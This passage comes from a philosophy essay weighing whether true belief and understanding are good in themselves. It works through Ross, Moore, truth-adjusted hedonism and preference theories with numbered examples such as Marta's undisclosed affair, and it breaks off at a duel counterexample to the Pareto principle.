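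The sum would change again if knowledge of general principles counted as the best kind. Ross thought it more valuable than knowledge of isolated facts because it explains more. Hurka adds that many writers also give more value to knowledge whose content extends further across space and time. The truth about Marta's marriage hardly extends at all, but it may explain a good deal in her own life, such as her husband's absences, the missing money and his quarrel with her sister.

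A person's understanding also doesn't depend simply on how many true beliefs they have. A physicist in 1890 who explained the tides with Newton's theory of gravity understood them far better than someone who had memorised accurate tide tables, even though Newton's theory is not strictly true. If understanding is what has value, *T* can't be a count of true beliefs, and a good approximation may be worth more than many exact truths.

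In 1939 Ross seems to have decided that intellectual activity, rather than knowledge, is good in itself. One attraction of this view is that it fits his usual claim that only states of mind, or relations between them, are good in themselves. Intellectual activity is a state of mind, while knowledge also depends on the world outside the mind. But if only the activity counts, an inquiry is no better in itself for reaching the truth. An eighteenth-century chemist who reasoned carefully to the existence of phlogiston, which doesn't exist, did as well as one who reasoned equally carefully to the existence of oxygen. Ross could say that knowing about oxygen is more useful, but a hedonist, who values knowledge only as a means, would agree.

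### What imagined universes can show

The strictest test of intrinsic value is whether a universe containing only the thing being valued would be good. We can't apply this test to true belief, because a belief's truth depends on things outside it. Ross avoids the problem by comparing whole universes that differ only in how much people understand.

Ross used a similar comparison to argue that virtue is good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a hedonist can resist his argument. Virtuous people usually produce more pleasure, so readers may prefer the virtuous universe because they expect it to be happier. Ross answered by supposing that more disease in the virtuous universe cancels out the extra pleasure. The hedonist can reply that virtuous people are more likely to find cures, so their universe would still be happier in the long run.

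The hedonist's reply works even better against the universe of understanding, because people who understand the laws of nature are the most likely to cure diseases. A pluralist can answer by stipulating that the two universes contain equal pleasure over their whole histories. If readers really imagine this, their judgement cannot be a response to a hidden difference in happiness. But they may fail to do so, because people learn throughout their lives that understanding helps, and they may keep favouring it out of habit even when told to suppose that it brings no extra happiness.

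People would therefore probably prefer the universe of understanding whether or not understanding is good in itself, so their preference is only weak evidence that it is. Pluralists can answer that people's approval of pleasure has a similar history, since pleasure steers animals towards food and mates. But anyone who has had a migraine has a reason to think pain is bad that doesn't depend on comparing universes, and nothing as direct supports the intrinsic value of understanding.

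Preference theorists can also agree with Ross about the two universes. He counts the desire for knowledge as part of virtue, so if the two populations are equally virtuous, they may be equally curious. The people who understand more would then have more of what they want.

Ross argued that if hedonism is true, the best life might include cruelty and "the light-hearted adoption of ill-grounded opinions", provided that these gave the most pleasure. Hedonists can reply that in our world they would not. Ross thought this reply missed the point, because the laws of nature might have been different. A consistent hedonist has to say that careless opinions would then be part of the best life, and some will accept that. Skelton raises the same problem for Ross, who denied that his own ideal life would be joyless on the ground that knowledge and virtue are among the surest sources of happiness, which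 is also true only because of how our world works.

Even if we share Ross's judgement, it does not follow that understanding adds value whatever else goes with it. Both of his universes contain pleasure and virtue, and Moore thought that knowledge might have little value alone but a great deal as part of a larger whole. If nobody in either universe ever felt any pleasure, it would be much less obvious that the one with more understanding was better.

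The comparison also shows only that *w* is greater than zero, not how large it is. We could estimate it by removing pleasure from the universe of understanding until neither universe seemed better, but few people would be confident about where to stop.

### Rough weights

Sidgwick challenged pluralists to say how they weigh truth against happiness. Rashdall answered that people already make such comparisons without a precise scale. He thought that reading Shakespeare is more valuable than freedom from toothache, but that there is a limit to how much toothache it would be reasonable to endure to read even the best hundred lines. He also denied that any amount of champagne could fully make up for losing *Hamlet*.

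These judgements are consistent, even though they imply that a large enough amount of a lower good can outweigh a little of a higher one but can never replace it altogether. The formula with a fixed *w* cannot represent them. Suppose instead that each additional pleasure of food and drink adds less value than the one before, and that such pleasures can never add more than 10 units to a life. If losing all intellectual interests would remove 12 units, no amount of champagne could make up for it. But losing a hundred lines of Shakespeare might remove only 1 unit, a loss worth accepting to avoid a week of toothache.

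Hedonists such as Moen may reply that pleasures at least share one dimension. People can rank sounds by loudness even when the sounds differ greatly in pitch, and Hurka suggests that pleasures may be comparable in the same way. Truth and pleasure have no such dimension in common. But a pluralist compares how good they are, and a person can be sure that one thing is much better than another without a unit for either. Skelton argues that even Ross should accept at least a rough common measure of this kind.

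A range of values for *w* still leaves the gap described in the previous section, and a small improvement to one of the acts may not close it. If *w* were exactly 6, telling Marta and staying silent would be equally good, and breaking the news a little more gently, so that it did 5.9 units of harm instead of 6, would make telling her better. If Joan can say only that *w* is somewhere between 4 and 8, the same improvement does not settle which act is better, because 5.9 is still in that range. Neither act is better than the other, and they are not exactly equal either. A consequentialist who tells people to do the best act has no advice for Joan, but one who tells them only to avoid an act if another is better can say that she may do either.

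People can discuss rationally how to weigh several goods even without criteria for weighing them, because rough weights still have to be consistent from one case to another. If Joan refuses to tell Marta a truth that would cause her 6 units of grief, but would tell her brother an equally important truth that would cause him 9, she has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or change her mind about one of them. John Rawls was therefore too pessimistic when he complained that if a theory has several basic principles and no criteria for weighing them, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end". He was criticising views like Ross's theory of duty, but the complaint applies equally to a list of goods.

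## Truth as what makes other goods better

Ross thought that understanding makes a universe better whatever else is in it. In "The Ideal", the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore argued instead that a true belief has little or no value on its own but greatly raises the value of some other things, above all love and the enjoyment of beauty.

Moore thought that personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty were by far the greatest goods we know, and that each has several parts. Someone who enjoys Beethoven's Fifth Symphony hears the notes and how they fit together, and feels an emotion that suits what she hears. Either the awareness or the emotion would be worth little alone, but together they are worth a great deal. Moore then asked whether it also matters that the object of the emotion is real.

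### Moore's three cases

Suppose three people each contemplate a beautiful valley with the same emotion. Vera sees a real valley and believes that it exists. Paul pictures a valley, as a reader of a novel might, and has no belief about whether it exists. Clara is convinced that her valley exists, but it doesn't. People who love nature or their friends are usually in Vera's position, and people who enjoy paintings of imaginary scenes are in Paul's. Moore thought that people who love someone for qualities that person lacks are in Clara's position, as are people who love God if there is no God.

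Moore thought all three have something of great value, because they respond with the right emotion to beautiful qualities. But Vera's state is much better than Paul's, and Clara's is worse. If the element they share is worth 10, for example, Vera's true belief might raise the total to 16, and Clara's false belief might lower it to 6. Paul's total stays at 10, and Moore thought it would stay there even if a valley just like the one Paul pictures happened to exist.

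As evidence, Moore offered judgements he expected his readers to share. People think the world would be better if real scenes replaced equally beautiful paintings of them, and they think it unfortunate to love someone who isn't as one believes. Most people, he wrote, would "feel some hesitation" in preferring the happiness of a madman convinced that the world is perfect to the state of a poet who only imagines a perfect world. Moore needs more than hesitation, because he ranks the madman's state definitely below the poet's.

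### Separating truth from usefulness

Moore saw that these judgements could have other sources. People act on their beliefs, so someone who loves a friend for a loyalty the friend lacks will count on help that never comes. He conceded that the chief importance of most knowledge lies in its "extrinsic advantages", which is as much as many hedonists would claim.

To set aside the usefulness of true belief, Moore imagined an illusion more complete and lasting than any in real life. A single person spends eternity contemplating beautiful scenery and enjoying the company of admirable people, and is never disappointed, though neither the scenery nor the people exist. Moore still thought this universe greatly inferior to one in which everything is as the person believes.

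But the better universe also contains real admirable people. Moore thought their existence a great good, so that universe would be better even if truth were worthless. He therefore added a universe in which the admirable people exist but the person imagines them without believing in them. He thought this universe was also much less good than the believer's. Suppose the people's existence adds 20 units and the other numbers stay the same. The believer's universe is worth 36, the imaginer's 30 and the deceived person's 6. The gap of 6 between the believer and the imaginer can't come from the people's existence, since they exist in both universes. But their existence accounts for 20 of the 30 units between the believer and the deceived person, so much of readers' reaction to the eternal illusion may have nothing to do with the deception.

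The comparison with the imaginer also has a weakness, because it isolates truth only if he feels exactly what the believer feels, and someone who thinks his friends are imaginary would hardly feel befriended. Readers may judge him worse off because they picture him feeling less.

Another of Moore's cases avoids this problem. Someone loves a worthy person who exists, but the qualities she loves, though exactly like his, are not his. Suppose Elena falls in love with a man on a train. A week later his identical twin, who has the same character and sincerely but wrongly remembers being on the train, comes to meet her. They marry, and neither ever finds out. Elena's feelings and her husband's merits are the same as they would have been if he had been the man on the train, but Moore thought such a state of affairs "not so satisfactory".

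Many readers will agree, though perhaps not for Moore's reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore treated love as admiration of a person's good qualities, which implies that we should love someone new more if they have those qualities to a higher degree. So he could not object if Elena knowingly chose the twin for being slightly kinder, because she would not be mistaken about anything. Readers who dislike the substitution because Elena was attached to one particular man would object to that choice too. The original case supports Moore only to the extent that her mistake is what troubles us.

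If Moore is right, a modest real good can be better than a splendid imaginary one. If Vera's true belief again adds 6, a plain hillside that would be worth 6 in a daydream is worth 12 when she really sees it and knows that she does. That is more than the 10 that Paul gets from his perfect valley. For the same reason, Moore thought that loving an imperfect human being may be better than loving God, if God doesn't exist.

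### Discounting false pleasures

Feldman and L. W. Sumner applied a similar idea to pleasure and happiness in general. Moore ranked universes, but they asked how well a life goes for the person living it. A standard example is a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when neither is true.

Feldman accommodates the example with truth-adjusted hedonism. He treats pleasure as an attitude, so people can take pleasure in something that isn't the case, and a pleasure taken in something true can count for more than an equally strong pleasure taken in something false. The businessman's false pleasures count for less whether or not he would mind the deception. Feldman built the theory for people who find the example convincing, but does not hold it himself.

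The theory's defenders have to say how large the discount is. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, points out that the businessman's mistake seems to call for a heavy discount, while a runner's pleasure at coming nineteenth, when she came twentieth, should lose almost none of its value. Defenders also have to say which pleasures rest on a false belief. Suppose a widower enjoys a rose garden partly for its scent and partly because he wrongly thinks his wife planted it. If 70 units of his pleasure come from the scent and 30 from the thought of his wife, halving only the part that rests on the false belief leaves 85.

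In Sumner's theory, welfare is authentic happiness. A person is well off if she is satisfied with her life and her satisfaction is informed and autonomous, meaning that she can assess and choose her own values. Mathison explains that being misinformed reduces the value of her happiness only to the extent that she would mind learning the truth. If the businessman would be devastated to learn it, his happiness counts for much less, but if he would not mind, it counts in full. Sumner believed in God as a young man, and when he stopped believing, he did not conclude that his earlier happiness had been worth less. He thought that nobody else was entitled to tell him that it had been.

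Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's conditions of authenticity lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism. The charge is understandable, since on Sumner's view a man who doesn't care whether his wife loves him loses nothing by being wrong about it. Mathison objects that if a deceived businessman's welfare is already as low as it would be if he knew the truth, finding out makes him no worse off, even though he is suddenly miserable. Mathison suggests that Sumner could lower the businessman's welfare by only half of the difference between his happiness while deceived and what it would be if he knew.

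Even this repaired view has a problem when the truth is better than a person believes. Mathison imagines Tina, who is pleased to finish fourth in an Olympic race and doesn't know that the three athletes ahead of her are about to be disqualified. If her welfare rises towards what it would be if she knew, she already benefits from happiness she hasn't yet felt.

### Halving and subtracting

The form of the discount for false belief matters as much as its size. A false belief might halve the value of any feeling that rests on it, or it might subtract 10 units.

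| What the false belief brings | Value if we ignore falsity | If falsity halves | If falsity subtracts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great pleasure | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| A slight pleasure | 5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| No feeling | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Grief over false news of a death | −40 | −20 | −50 |

Under the halving rule, truth matters only through the feelings that rest on it, so a false belief that nobody cares about does no harm. The subtracting rule, as applied in the table, is the pluralist view because it counts each false belief as a separate evil. To match a view like Moore's, it would have to subtract the 10 only when a feeling rests on the belief.

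The halving rule seems better for pleasures. Someone who is wrong about a whole marriage has lost more than someone who is wrong about a rose garden, and halving reflects this because the marriage gave more pleasure. Subtracting 10 treats the two mistakes alike, and it makes a slight false pleasure worse than no pleasure.

The two rules also give different advice about telling the truth. As before, learning that her late husband was unfaithful would lower Marta's happiness by 6 units. Suppose she would lose 4 units of pleasure in her memories and feel 2 units of grief. On the halving rule, her memories count for only 2, so telling her lowers the total by 4 instead of 6. No painful truth is worth telling for its own sake on this rule, unless something good later depends on it, such as a closer friendship with Joan. If the rule instead subtracts 10 for falsity, Marta's memories are worth −6,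 and telling her raises the total to −2, so Joan should tell her.

### Can false suffering matter less?

Suppose Tomas hears that his brother has died abroad. The news is false, but he grieves as much as if it were true, at a value of −40. His neighbour Ruth is grieving over a real death, at −30. A friend has time either to phone Tomas and tell him the truth or to sit with Ruth, and either act would end that person's grief. If we ignore falsity, phoning Tomas gains 40 and sitting with Ruth gains 30. If falsity subtracts 10 from the value of Tomas's grief, phoning him gains 50. But if falsity halves the badness of his grief, phoning him gains only 20, and the friend should sit with Ruth.

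A pill that ended Tomas's grief but left him believing his brother was dead would do as much good as the truth under the halving rule. Under the subtracting rule, it would gain 40 instead of 50, because he would still have the false belief.

Even more strangely, the halving rule implies that falsely telling one father his son is dead would do half as much harm as truthfully telling another father the same, even though both suffer equally.

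Mathison thinks suffering based on a false belief should count no less than suffering based on a true one. In one of his cases, Frank is deeply depressed because he thinks Jim doesn't love him, although Jim does. In another, Romeo kills himself out of grief for Juliet, who is only asleep. Mathison judges that both are as badly off as they would be if their beliefs were true. Feldman was less sure. He imagined a businessman pained by the false belief that nobody loves him, and reported "no clear intuitions" about whether the belief's falsity makes the pain better, worse or neither.

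Applying Sumner's rule to suffering gives an even less plausible result than halving. If Tomas's grief would vanish once he knew the truth, the rule implies that his present grief counts for nothing and that the phone call would not improve his welfare. Sumner wrote in 1996 that extending his theory to unhappiness was straightforward, but according to Mathison he has since come to think it is more complicated.

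Sumner's earlier work suggests why the extension fails. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) distinguishes pain, which is a sensation, from suffering, which is by nature an experience people dislike. A runner may enjoy the ache in her legs after a marathon, but nobody can be indifferent to their own suffering. How much someone suffers depends partly on what the situation means to them, and what it means to Tomas depends on what he believes, whether or not his beliefs are true.

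People may discount false grief because of the same confusion that Moore warned against in his argument about the eternal illusion. When Tomas learns the truth, everyone is relieved, and the whole affair looks less terrible than a real death would have been. It was less terrible because his brother was alive all along, which is a great good in itself, and not because the days of grief were any milder.

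A defender of truth could therefore discount false pleasures and count false suffering in full. But suppose a life spent entirely in illusion contains 100 units of pleasure and 60 of suffering. Ignoring falsity gives it a value of 40, and halving both feelings gives 20. Halving only the pleasure gives 50 − 60 = −10, which makes the life worse than no life at all, even though the person living it is glad to live it.

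It would be better to treat truth as adding to the value of happiness than to treat falsity as reducing it. The illusory life then keeps its value of 40, and a life that feels the same but rests on real friendships and achievements is worth more. Grief needs no discount, because Tomas's mistake neither adds such a bonus to his grief nor removes one. This departs in one respect from Moore, who thought a state involving false belief is worse than one involving only imagination.

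### Is a value found only in combination intrinsic?

On Moore's view, a true belief has almost no value by itself, but it isn't merely a means either, because the truth of Vera's belief is part of what is good rather than a cause of it. Similarly, the second of two rhyming words doesn't cause the rhyme and doesn't rhyme by itself, but there would be no rhyme without it.

Moore held that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts, even though each part keeps the same value inside the whole as outside it. If two parts are worth *a* and *b*, their combination may have a further value *c*, which belongs to the whole and not to either part, for a total of *a* + *b* + *c*. In Vera's case, her awareness and emotion together are worth 10, her true belief is worth 0, and *c* is 6. The value *c* is intrinsic to the whole because the match between Vera's belief and the valley is part of that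 whole.

Hurka describes another way to reach the same total, by letting the parts change in value when they come together. We could then say that Vera's enjoyment is worth 16 because her belief is true, or that her belief is worth 6 because she enjoys what she believes in. He thinks this reading fits knowledge and achievement better, since we usually think of them as states of a person.

Either reading gives consequentialists the same ranking of outcomes, so they needn't settle which is right before deciding what to do. But it matters for their theory that truth has no fixed worth. In the pluralist sum *V* = *H* + *w* × *T*, every important true belief adds the same amount, *w*, but on Moore's view *w* is 0 for a belief that no other good depends on and large for a belief about someone we love. If no one in a universe could love or enjoy anything, giving them many true beliefs would not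 make that universe better.

Moore may not have kept to this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in *Ethics* (1912) he several times listed knowledge among the goods that might be added to pleasure.

### The hedonist's reply

Feldman thinks objections to hedonism based on false pleasures rest on a mistake about point of view, according to a review of his book *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. People who pity the deceived businessman judge his life as observers who know what he doesn't, when they should imagine it from the inside. In his view, the deception makes the businessman's life worse only if it disturbs him, and hedonism already counts that loss of happiness.

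The reply works better for welfare than for the value of outcomes. Many people doubt that something can be bad *for* the businessman if it never affects his experience. But ranking outcomes requires an observer's point of view, since nobody lives through a whole outcome from the inside. A hedonist consequentialist can still hold that only what lives are like from the inside matters, but that is the claim in dispute, and the businessman's contentment doesn't establish it. How many people share Moore's judgement about such lives is a separate question, which researchers have since tested with surveys.

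Hedonists can also object that truth-adjusted hedonism isn't hedonism. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), Bramble defines hedonism so that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains must have been equally well off. That rules out Feldman's theory, because two businessmen with identical feelings would differ in welfare if only one was deceived. Feldman answers that his theory gives basic value only to pleasures and pains. The review objects that the theory still uses standards other than pleasure to decide how much each pleasure or pain counts, and so abandons hedonism's guiding idea that a life gets better only by containing more pleasure or less pain.

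If two equally pleasant lives can differ in value because one rests on truth, then something besides pleasure affects how good a life is, whether we call truth a separate good or a condition on the value of pleasure. Hedonists who want to keep the classical theory must therefore deny that the two lives differ in value. They can at least explain Tomas's grief without a special rule. It counts −40 because that is how bad it feels.

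## Truth as something people want: preference theories

On Sumner's theory, a deceived businessman's own attitude determines how much the deception harms him. Preference theorists apply this idea to every good, and those who are also consequentialists rank outcomes by how well each satisfies everyone's preferences.

Truth can matter in a preference theory in three ways. Theorists may disregard preferences that rest on false beliefs. People may want the truth for its own sake. And theorists have to decide whether a person benefits only if she gets what she wants, or whether it is enough that she believes she has it.

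### Correcting mistaken preferences

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which show in what he says and does, from the informed preferences he would have if he knew all the relevant facts. He calls an actual preference mistaken when it disagrees with the informed one. Ron, for example, has severe pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment. In fact medicine A is the best and B would be useless, so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thinks that ethics and welfare economics should be based on informed preferences.

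His reason is that our considered preferences depend on factual assumptions about the options. Ron assumes that B will cure him. If we correct that assumption, he will prefer a different medicine, but he will still want to get well. The facts help us work out how to give Ron what he wants.

Some preference theories count only the preferences a person would have with full information. These theories use the truth to decide which preferences count, but they do not imply that believing the truth is good for the person. Suppose Ron would choose medicine A if he were fully informed. A nurse gives him A, but he thinks it is B, and he recovers. Unless he also wants to know which medicine he is taking, his mistake does not make him worse off.

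Richard Brandt proposed a similar filter. He counted only "rational desires", roughly those a person would have if fully informed, and tested a desire by asking whether it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the relevant facts. Ron's wish for B would disappear as soon as he learned one fact. A smoker's craving may survive any amount of reflection on lung cancer, and would then pass the test. Brandt later gave up the whole approach because he saw no satisfactory way to handle desires that change over time. For example, someone might spend most of his life wanting rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, then switch to wanting easy listening a week before it.

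In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) argues that we don't need a filter to deal with mistakes like Ron's. He imagines someone who drinks from a polluted river. The drink is good for him in that it satisfies his thirst, but bad for him overall because being sick frustrates so many of his other desires. Ron's case is even easier, because he wants B only as a means to getting well, and Heathwood counts only what people want for its own sake. Since B would leave Ron ill, his actual desires already favour A. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood defends this use of actual desires against further objections, including the objection that some desires are irrational or base.

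The filter makes a real difference only when information would change what someone wants for its own sake. Suppose a man who has heard nothing but marching bands would love string quartets if he knew them well. On Harsanyi's theory, it may be better for him to hear a quartet tonight, even if it bores him. Heathwood denies that getting what you would want only under ideal conditions must be good for you. This seems right about the bored listener, though a theorist who agrees can still say that acquiring the taste would be good for the listener.

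Hausman and McPherson (2009) draw a more radical conclusion from mistaken preferences in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. They argue that because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them, welfare can't consist in satisfying preferences. Preferences are instead evidence of what is good for people, and this evidence is reliable when people care about their own interests and judge them reasonably well. On this view, false beliefs matter because they make preferences unreliable evidence. This view leaves open whether true belief is itself good for people.

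### Wanting the truth for its own sake

Harsanyi also thinks that people want to be right about their own lives. They "do not want to live in a fool's paradise", he writes. They want real success, love and respect, and would not settle for an illusion, even one that felt the same. Nozick's experience machine tests this claim. Harsanyi adds that curiosity is a desire in its own right. People sometimes seek information without expecting to enjoy it, just as they sometimes eat out of hunger without thinking about the pleasure of the meal.

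However, wanting real love is different from wanting true beliefs about love. A man who wants his wife to love him wants something to be true of her. If she loves him but he wrongly thinks she doesn't, his desire is satisfied even though he is miserable. His wish to avoid a fool's paradise may therefore be mostly a wish for a good reality, with true belief as a sign that he has it.

Harsanyi's explanation of the wish is also partly instrumental. He says that basing one's life on false assumptions is dangerous because they lead to bad decisions. This danger is no reason to reject a perfect illusion in which no decision ever goes wrong, but it may explain how people come to want truth for its own sake. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who studies mathematics because he needs it for calculations and gradually becomes fascinated by it. People might likewise begin by wanting true beliefs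 because they are useful, and come to want them even when they are not useful.

For a preference theorist, the origin of the desire doesn't matter. Sidgwick could say that people who want truth for its own sake want something that isn't worth wanting. A preference theorist who counts informed preferences can say this only of people who would lose the desire if they knew more. Ana, who accepted a shameful story about her grandfather because she wanted to believe the truth, wasn't confused about what truth is or how it would hurt her. Her preference for believing the story was mistaken only because the papers behind it were forgeries.

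Allan Hazlett (2013) argues in *A Luxury of the Understanding* that some people's love of truth is all there is to the value of true belief. He rejects the view that true belief is better for us than false belief, and holds that it is at most sometimes valuable for the believer's wellbeing. He gives the example of Karen, a tennis player who is better off overrating her ability because it gives her confidence. He also rejects the view that truth is the aim of belief, which some philosophers use to explain why true beliefs are good as beliefs.

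Suppose Karen's confidence is worth 5 units to her. If she doesn't care whether her opinion of herself is accurate, she is better off mistaken. If she cares with a strength of 2, she is still better off mistaken, though by less. If she cares with a strength of 8, she is better off knowing how good she is. A pluralist would assign some value to her self-knowledge in all three cases.

Harsanyi agrees with Hazlett that the value of true belief depends on the person. He counts the desire for knowledge and understanding among the basic desires most people share, but he thinks intellectual activity would have no intrinsic value for creatures who had no curiosity and disliked mental effort, even if they understood that science was useful. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon held the opposite view, that people want such things because they see that these things are good. Harsanyi asks how people could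 know that. He thinks they know friendship is good from their own or other people's experience of how friends satisfy their needs and desires.

Parfit (1984) describes the same disagreement about deception in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. Some philosophers think that people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them, while preference theorists think that deception is bad for people because they don't want it. Both sides agree that deception is bad for most people, but they disagree about anyone who truly doesn't mind it. If we added understanding to Ross's less enlightened universe, but nobody there wanted it or anything it led to, a preference theorist would see no improvement.

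Preference theorists can still say that truth is good as an end for someone like Ana, who wants it for its own sake. But its goodness depends on her wanting it, so the same true belief could be worthless to her brother.

That dependence causes trouble if we add up satisfied desires. Parfit imagines that someone injects you with a harmless drug that makes you wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which is always at hand. Neither the desire nor its satisfaction is pleasant or painful. The sum of your satisfied desires rises enormously, but Parfit doesn't think your life goes better. Curiosity raises the same problem. If a phone gave its owner a daily craving to know how far a stranger had walked, and then satisfied it, she would gain a strongly wanted true belief every day. Parfit finds it more plausible to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, or a substantial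 part of it. That version gives great weight to a settled wish to live without illusions and none to the craving.

### Getting what one wants, or only thinking so

Parfit's best-known objection to simple preference theories uses a case in which you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, feel sympathy, and strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and he recovers without your ever hearing of it. If getting what you want is always good for you, his recovery makes your life go better. Parfit finds this implausible.

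Parfit's solution, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. The traveller's wish is about someone else's life, so it does not count. Your wish not to be deceived is about your own life, so a successful deception is bad for you even if you never discover it. Parfit contrasts this with Preference-Hedonism, which counts only preferences about features of one's life that are detectable by introspection. On that theory, someone who wants not to be deceived is just as well off if he wrongly believes that nobody is deceiving him.

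It isn't always clear which desires are about one's own life. Parfit considers a father in exile who can never learn what happens to his children. On the Success Theory, Parfit thinks, it isn't bad for the father if an avalanche kills one of them. But it is bad for him if their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, because he strongly wanted to be a successful parent. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, objects that the theory leaves out too much. When a devoted fan's team wins, that seems to be a good thing in the fan's life, although the desire is about the team.

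Heathwood's own theory excludes the unseen recovery in another way. He holds that a person benefits when she wants something for its own sake and believes at the time that it is so. The benefit is as large as the desire is strong, and if she believes that it isn't so, she is harmed by the same amount. The traveller never learns of the recovery, so it does nothing for him. But Al Gore benefited in full while he was delighted and mistakenly believed that he had won the American presidency in 2000. Heathwood also argues that being pleased about something just is wanting it and believing that it is so, which makes his theory a form of hedonism as well as a preference theory.

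There is also a view between these two. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* discusses whether people must know, or at least believe, that they have what they want in order to benefit from it. A theorist who says yes, but still insists that they must really have it, requires both fact and belief. Suppose that the traveller's wish has a strength of 10, and that a frustrated wish counts as −10:

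| What happens to the stranger | What the traveller believes | Only the facts count | Only belief counts | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He recovers | He recovered | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| He recovers | No opinion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| He dies | He recovered | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| He dies | He died | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If only the facts count, it makes no difference whether the traveller's belief is true, false or missing, because his wish is satisfied whenever the world matches it. On such a theory, true belief is valuable only when a person's wish is about her own beliefs, like the wish to know whether the stranger recovered. If only the person's belief counts, it makes no difference whether that belief is true either.

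Truth matters directly only if a desire must be both fulfilled and believed to be fulfilled to benefit someone, and then it can count for or against the believer. A true belief that the stranger recovered is worth 10 more to the traveller than a false one, much as Moore thought that a true belief could raise the value of love. But if the stranger dies, a false belief that he recovered leaves the traveller at 0, and learning the truth brings the traveller down to −10. A theorist who wants to say that the false belief is also bad for the traveller would have to add a wish not to be mistaken.

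Heathwood thinks that a deceived life can be high in welfare and still rank low on other scales, such as dignity or achievement, and that people who object to theories like his confuse welfare with these. A reader who disagrees can add to his theory that a satisfaction counts for more when the belief behind it is true. This adapts Feldman's adjustment to hedonism, and it gives truth a value that doesn't come from the person wanting it. A consequentialist can also keep Heathwood's theory of welfare unchanged and count dignity or achievement separately when ranking outcomes.

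### A considered wish not to know

Marta is a harder case for preference theories. Her late husband had an affair, and she does not know about it. Years ago, after careful thought, she told her friend Joan that if he ever had one, she would rather not hear of it, because she knows how she takes bad news. Such wishes are common enough, since many people avoid information they could easily get. Joan now has letters that reveal the affair, and nothing Marta will ever do depends on them.

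If informed preferences are those of someone who knows all the relevant facts, it is hard to say whether Marta's wish not to find out about the affair is informed. The affair is a relevant fact, and if she knew about it, she could no longer want not to find out, but could at most want to forget.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, describes a better approach, which is to ask what an informed Marta would want for the actual, uninformed Marta. If the informed Marta would want Joan to burn the letters, then burning them is better for the actual Marta. We then need the truth about the marriage to work out that Marta is better off not knowing it. On Ross's view, by contrast, Marta's ignorance is a loss even if she has good reasons for preferring it.

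Harsanyi's position is less clear. He says that being mistaken about important facts will have to count as undesirable, though it may become desirable under special conditions. He also says that a person's own informed preferences must determine how much her pleasures from false beliefs count, and he presumes that most people would count them for less. But if Marta's informed preferences determine this, her mistake isn't undesirable for her at all, and the general presumption against error can only be a guess about what most people would prefer.

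Marta might also be content whatever Joan does. If Joan tells her, she may come to terms with it and be glad that she knows. If Joan says nothing, she may go on being glad of her memories. Parfit noticed a similar problem in choosing between going to a party and staying home to read *King Lear*. If the better choice is whichever one a person ends up preferring, each choice may turn out better than the other, which is a contradiction. His answer is to compare how strong the preferences would be. If Marta would be glad to know at a strength of 2, and glad of her undisturbed memories at a strength of 5, then silence is better for her.

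The answer may depend on how we imagine the informed Marta. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, notes that preferences can be idealised in different ways, which may give significantly different results. A Marta who had read the letters a week ago might beg Joan to burn them. A Marta who had lived with the knowledge for ten years might want to be told, because it explained so much about her life. A Marta who knew the facts only intellectually might not care. Tomasik finds the problem troubling, but thinks it better to choose some plausible procedure than not to idealise at all.

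Theorists risk choosing the procedure that gives the answer they already favour. Someone who thinks everyone should face the truth will call the ten-year Marta wise and the one-week Marta upset. Heathwood suspects that many people who idealise preferences secretly believe some things are worth wanting and others are not. If so, it would be more honest to list truth among the goods, as pluralists do.

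Fumagalli's defence answers part of this worry. He distinguishes informed preferences from "ideal" ones, which would require complete information and unlimited mental ability, and he rejects theories that rely on ideal ones. Informed preferences are those people can form with accurate information and careful judgement. How much information they need can vary with the person and the choice. Marta's wish can therefore count as informed even though she hasn't read the letters, provided she understands what affairs are like and how she would probably react.

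Critics object that economists can't reconstruct informed preferences reliably, because the evidence often supports several conflicting versions. Fumagalli replies that economists can draw on several kinds of evidence, such as which choices people would make again and whether they understand the options. When uncertainty remains, economists can often set limits. If the amount someone will pay for a thing varies with how a seller describes it, for example, they can still estimate a minimum and maximum.

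This reply works when all the values in the range have the same sign. If the different versions of Marta give being told a value between −6 and −2, Joan should keep quiet. If their values run from −6 to +4, the range doesn't determine what is better for Marta. Pluralists face the same kind of gap when they can say only roughly how much a true belief is worth. Preference theorists avoid it only when people's preferences are clear and stable enough.

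Fumagalli counts informed preferences mainly because satisfying them tends to bring people more of what matters to their welfare than satisfying ill-informed ones does. This is a good reason in Ron's case. But it makes information valuable as a means to getting what one wants, and Marta wants, among other things, not to have the information.

### Agreement that rests on error

So far we have considered one person's beliefs and desires at a time. Consequentialists also have to combine different people's preferences, and false beliefs cause a new kind of problem when they do.

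Economists usually assume the Pareto principle, which in its simplest form holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a counterexample. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and dying at −5. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so for him the expected value of fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, which is better than 0. Both men prefer the duel, so the principle implies that society should prefer it.

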